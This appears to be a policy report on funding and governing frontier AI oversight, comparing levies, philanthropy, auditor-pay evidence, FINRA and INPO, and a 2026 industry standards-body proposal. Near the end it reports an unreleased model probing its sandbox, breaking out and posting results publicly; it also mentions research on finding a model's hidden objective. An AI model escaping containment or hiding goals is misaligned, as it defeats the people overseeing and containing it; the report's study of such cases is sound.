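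The SEC used this power to shrink the PCAOB. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the budget fell by $37.6 million, or 9.4%, and that board members took a pay cut. The PCAOB expected to end 2026 with 817 staff, 47 fewer than a year earlier. The levy fell by more than 18%.

A levy like this gives an overseer little protection from the president, who can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners. Congress can still abolish the PCAOB. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan.

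### How to split $200 million between three companies

A levy on frontier developers needs a formula, and the choice of formula affects how the companies behave. Suppose an overseer needs $200 million a year. The PCAOB's budget is about $443,000 per employee. At that rate, $200 million would pay for around 450 people. An AI overseer could probably afford fewer, because it would also need a lot of computing power.

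In a hypothetical example, three companies pay for the overseer. Company A has 60% of the industry's revenue, B has 30% and C has 10%. The overseer tests two models from A, two from B and six from C. It can charge by revenue, charge by the number of models tested, or raise half the money each way.

| Formula | A pays | B pays | C pays | Income left if the largest payer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
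| By revenue | $120 million | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million, with 8 models to test |
| By models tested | $40 million | $40 million | $120 million | $80 million, with 4 models to test |
| Half and half | $80 million | $50 million | $70 million | $120 million, with 8 models to test |

Charging by revenue favours small companies that release many models. C causes 60% of the testing but pays for 10% of it, while A pays three times what it costs to test its own models. But an extra test costs a developer nothing, so no one saves money by hiding a model or calling a new one a minor update. Companies would instead have a reason to understate their AI revenue. This would be easy for a company like Google, which puts AI into search, advertising and office software and could argue for years about how much of that income to count.

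Charging by models tested makes each company pay for the work it causes and rewards those that release fewer models. That could improve safety if C has been releasing models carelessly. But C may be a young company with little money. If the three companies had combined revenue of $50 billion, C would pay 2.4% of its revenue and A only 0.13%. C would also have a good reason to withhold its next model from testing, unless the overseer decides which models count.

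A company saves more by avoiding a test if it has fewer models to test. If A submits one model instead of two, the overseer has nine to test, and A's share of the $200 million falls from $40 million to about $22 million. If C submits five models instead of six, it saves only about $9 million. In both cases the other companies pay more, so they have a reason to report a rival that hides a model.

If half the income comes from a charge on revenue and half from test fees, A pays $60 million based on its revenue and $20 million for its tests. B pays $30 million and $20 million, and C pays $10 million and $60 million. Both incentives remain but are weaker, and no company supplies more than 40% of the income.

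The overseer could lose its largest payer if that company went bankrupt, stopped making frontier models or moved its business abroad. The effect would depend on the formula. Under the revenue formula, losing A would cut the overseer's income by 60% but its work by only 20%. To keep its income at $200 million, it would have to raise B's bill from $60 million to $150 million and C's from $20 million to $50 million. Those increases might drive out C as well.

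Under the testing formula, C is the largest payer. If C left, the overseer would lose 60% of its income and 60% of its work, but it would still have staff and equipment to pay for. If its budget stayed the same, A and B would owe $100 million each. Under the mixed formula, if A left, B and C would each pay $100 million, which is $50 million more for B and $30 million more for C.

Of the three formulas, the mixed one is the safest for the overseer in this example, though its parts need not be weighted equally. A better version would cover permanent costs with revenue-based fees and keep the charge per test low enough that no one avoids testing because of it. The overseer also needs a reserve. If it collected an extra 10% a year, it could save $120 million in six years, enough to replace A's payments for one year under the revenue formula. Without a reserve, A's managers could threaten to leave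 whenever they disliked a decision. Regulators in New York, where large developers together pay DIGIT's costs, will need to watch for the same problem.

### Two Supreme Court rulings on funding outside the annual budget

The Supreme Court has rejected two constitutional versions of an argument sometimes made against fees and levies, that an agency shouldn't have money Congress doesn't vote on every year.

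In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the US Supreme Court upheld the funding of a regulator of lenders by seven votes to two. Congress lets the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a limit. A trade association for payday lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that spending needs an appropriation. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise spending for designated purposes. The law that created the bureau did both, so Congress could let the funding continue from year to year.

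The victory did not secure the bureau's income. In February 2025, its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had more than $700 million. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. An AI overseer funded the same way could lose its income if the president appointed a head who didn't want to ask for it. Congress could reduce this risk by making the payments automatic, although the head of the agency might still refuse to spend the money.

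In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress can let an agency set the rate of a levy. Telecommunications companies pay part of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets one every quarter, using financial estimates from a private nonprofit company. In 2025 the rate was more than a third of the revenue subject to the levy. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax.

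The Court upheld the system by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that Congress had set both a minimum and a maximum by telling the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for purposes described in the law. The private company could help with the calculations because the FCC kept the final decision.

Together, these rulings leave Congress a lot of freedom. It could give an AI overseer a permanent source of income, or let an agency adjust a levy every quarter as the number of models changes. An industry body could estimate the cost of testing, as long as a public agency supervised it and decided what companies owed. Congress would need to specify in the law what the money was for and how much was enough. "Enough to test every covered model within 30 days" would probably be clearer than the standard the Court accepted in the telephone case.

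### Foundations and philanthropy

Congress has also created charities that raise money for particular agencies. The best known are the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health and the CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each has raised more than $1 billion since the mid-1990s. The FDA has a smaller one, the Reagan-Udall Foundation. These charities can accept donations that would cause legal trouble for the agency if it took them directly, then spend the money on research, equipment or temporary staff.

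A similar body could help the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A bipartisan bill first introduced in 2024, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, would create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology to support NIST. The foundation could pay for fellowships and test equipment without waiting for the next federal budget.

Setting up such a foundation can take years. Congress authorised the one for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990, but it didn't start work until 1996. Congress approved the Reagan-Udall Foundation in 2007 and then kept the FDA from funding it for its first few years, because some members worried about industry influence.

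It is reasonable to worry that outside funders will try to influence the work they pay for. In 2012, the National Football League pledged $30 million for research on brain injuries through the foundation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The league later objected when the NIH chose one of its critics to lead a $16 million study. The NIH kept the researcher and paid for the study itself. The agreement ended in 2017 with more than half of the pledge unspent.

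In 2018, the NIH stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after an internal review found that its staff had sought money from alcohol companies. The companies had pledged most of the cost through a foundation. A foundation solves the legal problem of who may accept a gift, but donors and officials can still talk to each other, and a donor who pays in instalments can stop paying.

Philanthropists can also fund oversight, and their money can arrive faster than any other kind when one person decides. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR depend on it. But the sums are small by the standards of public regulation. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, promised $500 million over five years for many kinds of work on AI and society. If all of it went to a single overseer, it would provide $100 million a year, half of the $200 million in the levy example.

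Many of the largest potential donors made their money in AI. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in the company's shares. An evaluator that took such a gift would not answer to Anthropic's managers, but its donors would lose money if its findings hurt the company. Donors with no stake in AI avoid this problem, though they can still lose interest.

### The Alignment Project

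Britain's AI Security Institute has raised money from companies whose models it tests. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research into making AI systems act as people intend. The fund began with more than £15 million and backers that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, charities and public research agencies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

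OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Some other contributions were meant for particular uses. For example, Canada's AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million for Canadian research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Sixty projects won grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out several safeguards for this process. Officials consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onward. Staff who help an applicant can't sit on the panel that assesses the final proposal. The panel makes recommendations, and a separate selection board decides.

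OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money would not influence the selection process and would fund additional projects that experts had already vetted. This timing is a useful safeguard because a company that pays after the review has less opportunity to shape it.

However, the fund's rules give donors more influence than OpenAI's promise suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Under the institute's *How to apply*, funders other than the British government may also set their own grant terms, and any limits on publication depend partly on who pays. A developer could use these rules to favour research that suits its products or to delay an awkward result. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so.

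Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid in a small field. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release, lists the project's advisory board. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants, and Zico Kolter, who became chair of OpenAI's safety and security committee in 2024. Bengio may have had no part in the decision on LawZero, but the guidance to applicants doesn't explain how officials handle such cases. Officials could publish who stepped aside from each decision at almost no cost.

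City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued more broadly, when the project began, that its heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence. The institute can reply that the money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay its own testers. This matters because OpenAI couldn't cut the testing budget by withdrawing its gift. But officials who want OpenAI to give again may hesitate to embarrass it. The safeguards cover how the institute chooses grants but don't separate the people who raise money from the people who test donors' models.

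The Council on Foreign Relations proposal to spend industry money on shared testing equipment would avoid much of this problem. Developers could pay through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which would serve every evaluator. It is less clear whether research grants would avoid the problem, because a study of how to detect deception in a model, for example, could later help officials decide what a developer has to prove.

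The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project raised money quickly but has been a less reliable source of continuing support. The institute originally promised decisions in November 2025, and it announced the grants the following February, when it also said a second round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

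## Does it matter who pays the checker?

Britain's officials wrote rules for the Alignment Project because a donor's money can influence a decision even if the donor never asks for anything. Researchers have measured such influence in other industries, mostly where a company pays the people who check it. The best study comes from western India, where economists changed who hired and paid pollution auditors, then sent second teams to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

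### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures water and air pollutants, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work.

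Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| Feature | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
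| Payment | The plant pays about $480 on average | A central pool pays a flat fee of about $900 |
| Re-checks | None that affect the auditor | A second team repeats 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

The ordinary price was too low to cover a proper audit, which cost about $800 for a textile plant, the most common type in the sample. Many auditors therefore probably made up some readings. Near the end of the experiment, second teams also visited some of the ordinary plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants emitted more dust than the law allowed, but the second teams found that 59% did. Auditors had also put 73% of the plants just under the limit, while the second teams found only 19% there. A made-up reading just under the limit is convenient because it passes without looking suspiciously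 good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme. Some cheating continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, while the second teams found 14% there.

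About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

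Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four parts. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give clear answers. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who faced re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random couldn't measure much if the fee didn't cover laboratory costs.

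Two comparisons give weak evidence about the effects of separate parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, compared with the others. Audit firms that had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results.

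The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the plants under the new rules paid nothing for their audits and the experiment did not test a levy. If the plants had funded the pool, they might have fought over the levy formula or lobbied to reduce the fee. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and second teams might learn to collude over a longer period. They estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

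### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, a loan that investors can trade. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Better company finances can't explain this, because both agencies were rating the same companies.

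The average increase in ratings was modest, about a fifth of a rating category, according to a summary of the study (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). It saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. But the increase appeared only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as on bonds that probably brought higher fees.

A higher rating can be just as accurate as a lower one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that once issuers paid them, agencies predicted defaults more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. One explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency that works for it under contract. This could explain part of the pattern Jiang and colleagues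 found, since private information probably matters most for weaker borrowers. It less convincingly explains why ratings rose where fees were higher.

The disagreement matters for AI because developers control what outsiders see. A developer may show more to an evaluator it hires and trusts than to one someone else chose. If so, barring developers from choosing their evaluators could make evaluators more independent but less informed, unless a law guarantees them access.

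The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit ratings the closest comparison to developers funding their own evaluators, and says that charging issuers for ratings undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The study of the 1970s can't show how much this practice contributed to the crisis, which involved mortgage securities far more complicated than ordinary company bonds.

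Evidence from factories also suggests a modest effect. Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations of their standards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits by a single company, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 per audit, compared with 6.5).

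Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap. But they included the payer only as a background factor, and it wasn't assigned at random. Brands usually decided who would pay, and they might have paid for audits themselves when they expected trouble, although interviews suggested they didn't decide this way. No second team counted the violations, so the data show how many problems auditors reported but not how many they missed.

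Other features of the audits mattered about as much as who paid. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so four extra courses would offset nearly all of the difference between payers. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. An overseer that chose the payer carefully but sent the same poorly trained people every year could lose much of the benefit.

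Having companies pay their own auditors probably did more damage in Gujarat because so little else kept the auditors honest. Their fees didn't cover the work, and the regulator, which thought the reports unreliable, reviewed most of them only as a formality. The factory auditors worked for one of the world's largest firms in the field, which had a reputation to protect with the brands. The two industries are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but having someone check the auditors might limit the harm even if companies continue to pay them.

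### Inspecting the auditors

The United States has taken this approach to auditing since 2002. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work and can punish the auditors. Some foreign governments have barred it from inspecting auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sell shares in the United States.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these bans to compare foreign companies' auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Before inspections began, the two groups showed no observable difference. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection did better on measures such as their willingness to warn that a client might fail or to report weak financial controls. Lamoreaux found this in countries both with and without their own audit regulator.

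Governments that kept the inspectors out may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, and a warning that a company might fail can be wrong. But the two groups were similar before inspections, which makes the result more convincing. Investors' behaviour also supports it. Inspections affected American companies at different times, depending on their auditors and when their financial years ended. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used this timing and found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits once inspections had begun, a sign that investors found the accounts more credible.

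These studies suggest that public inspection can improve private audits without changing who pays for them. They don't show that the payer is unimportant, because clients paid the auditors in both of Lamoreaux's groups. The improvement also depends on inspectors having access to the auditors. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban companies from American stock markets if their auditors remained closed to inspection, and in December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had gained full access to audit firms in China and Hong Kong for the first time. Access to a large market was valuable enough to change China's position, which gives some support to making early access to models a condition of sale in Britain.

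### Deadlines and gifts

Money can also affect oversight through the conditions attached to it. The FDA accepted drug-review deadlines in return for industry fees, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before those deadlines. The odds of a drug later leaving the market for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a drug later getting the FDA's strongest warning label were about 4.4 times as high.

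Few medicines are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the first estimate was very uncertain. The data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to almost 28 times the odds of withdrawal. FDA staff said the dataset contained errors and disputed the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction but maintained that approvals close to a deadline carried more risk. The original ratios are therefore a reason to worry about deadlines, but a poor measure of how much harm they do. Even a firm link would not show that haste caused the problems, because reviewers may take longest over the medicines that are hardest to judge.

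The possible harm comes from the deadline, and a regulator funded entirely by taxes could face the same deadline. An AI overseer with 30 days to test each model would have far less time than the FDA, which usually takes six months or more. The overseer's staff should be able to report that they haven't finished, and the law should specify whether the model can go on sale in the meantime. If the overseer published the date of every decision, outsiders could check whether models cleared on the last day caused more problems than others.

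Gifts can influence an inquiry even earlier, when officials decide what to ask, as happened with the NIH's cancelled trial of moderate drinking. Researchers planned to randomly assign about 7,800 older adults to have one drink a day or none, and follow them for around six years. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and other drinks companies had pledged nearly $68 million of the cost through the NIH's foundation.

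The foundation was supposed to keep the companies away from the research. But NIH's internal review found that staff at its alcohol institute had been in touch with the industry before other scientists had a chance to compete for the grant, and had kept this from colleagues. Reviewers also objected to the design. The trial was large enough to detect a heart benefit, but too small and too short to show whether a daily drink caused more cancer. The companies wouldn't have needed to alter the results, because an honest report of that trial could still have made drinking look safer than it is. NIH ended the study after 105 people had enrolled.

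The scandal shows that a rule against interfering with results is too narrow, because whoever helps choose the question can influence the answer. For example, an AI developer could pay for excellent tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons, and none of whether the model deceives its users. One scandal can't show how often gifts distort research.

### What could work for frontier AI

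A central pool is the easiest part of the Gujarat reforms to copy. Developers would pay a levy into the pool, and an overseer would use it to pay each evaluator a set fee, so evaluators would not lose income from a developer by giving its model a bad report. Even METR, which refuses payment from developers, might be able to accept money from such a pool. The fee would have to cover the full cost of an evaluation, or evaluators would have the same reason to cut corners as Gujarat's auditors.

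Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but frontier AI might have only three or four evaluators qualified to run a difficult test. Ruling out one that had recently worked for the developer and another that lacked the right specialists might leave only one. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The developer still wouldn't choose its auditor, which is probably the main benefit of assignment. The overseer could publish its reasons for each appointment and draw lots when several evaluators were equally suitable.

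Assignments would probably need to last longer than a year, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's models and tools work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work in which an auditor needs time to learn about the client. Since returning factory auditors reported fewer violations, the overseer could keep the same organisation for several years but change some of its staff.

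Re-checks would also work better if the overseer repeated a few results from every audit instead of a few whole audits. Suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year and the overseer repeats a fifth of the audits, which is two. If 29% of audits were false, it would have only about an even chance of catching one. If 29% of the results in an audit were false, re-running ten at random would expose at least one false result about 97% of the time.

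That calculation assumes the second team can tell whether a result is false. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. AI tests are less settled. If an evaluator reports a way past a model's safeguards, a second team can repeat the steps to see whether they work. But if the evaluator reports finding nothing, the second team can't easily confirm this, because it may miss the same weakness. Unfortunately, an evaluator that wanted to please a developer would be most likely to report finding nothing.

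One answer is to plant a flaw and see whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and waits to see if the inspector reports it. Similarly, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Such exercises can show which evaluators are competent and how much access they need, though evaluators might become good at finding planted flaws and still miss natural ones.

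Gujarat's accuracy bonus rewarded auditors whose readings matched those of a second team. A similar bonus for AI evaluators would be risky while AI tests remain unsettled, because it could penalise the only evaluator skilled enough to find a hidden danger. An overseer could instead pay extra for finding serious flaws that another team can reproduce.

The need for secrecy limits how many people can do this checking. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Giving a second team access adds to that risk. A few public inspectors with security clearance could work at the developer's offices, using a preserved copy of the model that the evaluator tested. They could also read the evaluator's records, as PCAOB inspectors do with auditors' records, to see which tests it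 ran and whether it left any bad results out of its report. This would take a small staff and wouldn't require agreement on the perfect test, but the inspectors would need a legal right to the records.

Auditors' working conditions under the White House accord will be closer to Gujarat's old system, because each company will choose and pay its own auditors and the accord gives no public body the power to inspect their work. The Super Intelligence Force could ask the companies to let government testers recheck some of the results, but the companies could refuse. Accurate reports might not change much anyway, since the plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution were the ones likely to face severe penalties, and the accord has no such penalties.

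## Can AI companies run their own overseer?

Two American self-regulatory organisations, one for stockbrokers and one for nuclear power stations, have lasted for decades. Each works alongside a government agency that can put a firm out of business or shut a plant. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not work alongside such an agency.

### How FINRA works

American brokers have had an association of this kind since 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. Until 1983, a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead. Congress removed that option, so a firm that FINRA expels now generally has to leave the business.

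FINRA has around 4,000 staff, who oversee roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It spends over $1 billion a year, and nearly all of its income comes from the industry. Firms pay according to their revenue, number of brokers and trading, similar to the mixed levy in the $200 million example. Fines have supplied less than a tenth of FINRA's income in recent years. FINRA sets no target for fines, which reduces the temptation to punish firms for the money.

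Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry members on the board. Firms elect seven of the industry members, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. The board picks the public governors.

The SEC can reject FINRA's rules. It publishes most proposals for comment and has up to about 240 days to decide. Some changes, including new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

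Some of these safeguards came after a scandal. In 1994, two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices for many large companies' shares, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the brokers' association, by then 57 years old, had failed to police its own members. It censured the association, made it spend $100 million on better enforcement and required it to fill at least half its board seats with people from outside the industry.

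### Madoff and other failures

Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage that belonged to FINRA, and he had been a senior figure in the brokers' association and chairman of Nasdaq. When he was arrested in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his firm repeatedly. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that examiners saw facts that deserved more questions, but noted that the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA had no power to regulate.

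The SEC had that power and also failed. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never checked with an outside party whether his trades took place. The Madoff case is therefore weak evidence that public regulators do better than private ones.

FINRA did worse in the case of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through an offshore bank. The same committee found that at least five sources had warned FINRA about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and therefore doubted that FINRA could act. An AI overseer with a fixed list of dangers could make the same mistake with a warning about a danger not on the list.

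More recent critics say FINRA is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but it based its count on public records.

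The evidence on FINRA suggests that a self-regulator can be lenient towards its large members even when outsiders hold most of its board seats and a government agency supervises it. FINRA's record doesn't show how brokers would behave without it, because the alternative might be a larger SEC or a small one that visited each firm once a decade.

### How INPO works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging example. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies that ran nuclear plants had founded INPO by December.

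INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants, who know the work and can bring ideas back to their own plants. The team watches operators, inspects equipment and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives learn how the plants compare at a private annual meeting. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the peers whose opinion matters most to them. It can also raise the plant's insurance premium, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades.

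The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably contributed to this decline, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners had good commercial reasons to keep reactors running.

INPO sometimes needed the government's help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. In March 1987, the commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left the following year. But both INPO and the commission's inspectors missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor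 vessel.

INPO had advantages that a club of AI developers would lack. Most nuclear companies had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they worked, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Nuclear companies also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. AI developers share some of that danger, since the break-in at Hugging Face brought scrutiny on the whole industry. But a developer may also gain customers when a rival has to withdraw a model.

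| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 3,200 firms | Every operator of a US nuclear plant | Three founders |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of the right to do business | Loss of insurance and trouble with the regulator | None announced |
| Government agency behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak when it began | Very strong |
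| Publication of findings | Disciplinary decisions are mostly public | Reports are confidential | Unknown |

The secrecy of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) encourages frankness but leaves the public unable to judge its work. An anti-nuclear group sued for INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. AI developers might welcome a similar arrangement, but outsiders would then have to trust the companies and the overseer they run.

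An industry can easily copy the form of INPO without its independence, as the oil industry did. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling and warned against putting it inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. The industry still started its Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobby group.

### Hassabis's proposal

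In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA. It would be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time. He stepped down in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

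Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need excellent engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download. The essay doesn't specify how many seats each group would have. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted an independent majority, with members such as winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

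The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published its models. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. These labs would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet important staff, protect their systems from hackers and pay for safety research.

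At first, developers would voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter to begin with. It would consult developers when writing the first tests, but later write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

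Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the government could require frontier models to pass them before sale in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Some of these details need work. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over a model the day before release. Quarterly updates are fast compared with federal rules, but the leading model would typically change almost twice between updates. A developer could also keep its scores just below the thresholds, though Hassabis expects the opposite. He told Axios that being tested would bring prestige by showing that a company mattered.

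A review before release would also come too late for accidents inside a laboratory. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that engineers were testing in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. Hassabis's body would have had no reason to see the model at that stage. The model had received conflicting instructions about where to post its results. It spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

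The step from voluntary to compulsory testing is the most important part of the plan, but Hassabis doesn't set a date for it or say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the developers decided, they could keep finding faults in the tests for years. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but told reporters that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, according to Kahn. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Congress could address Bengio's first concern by setting a date, for example by making the tests compulsory after 18 months unless it voted to delay.

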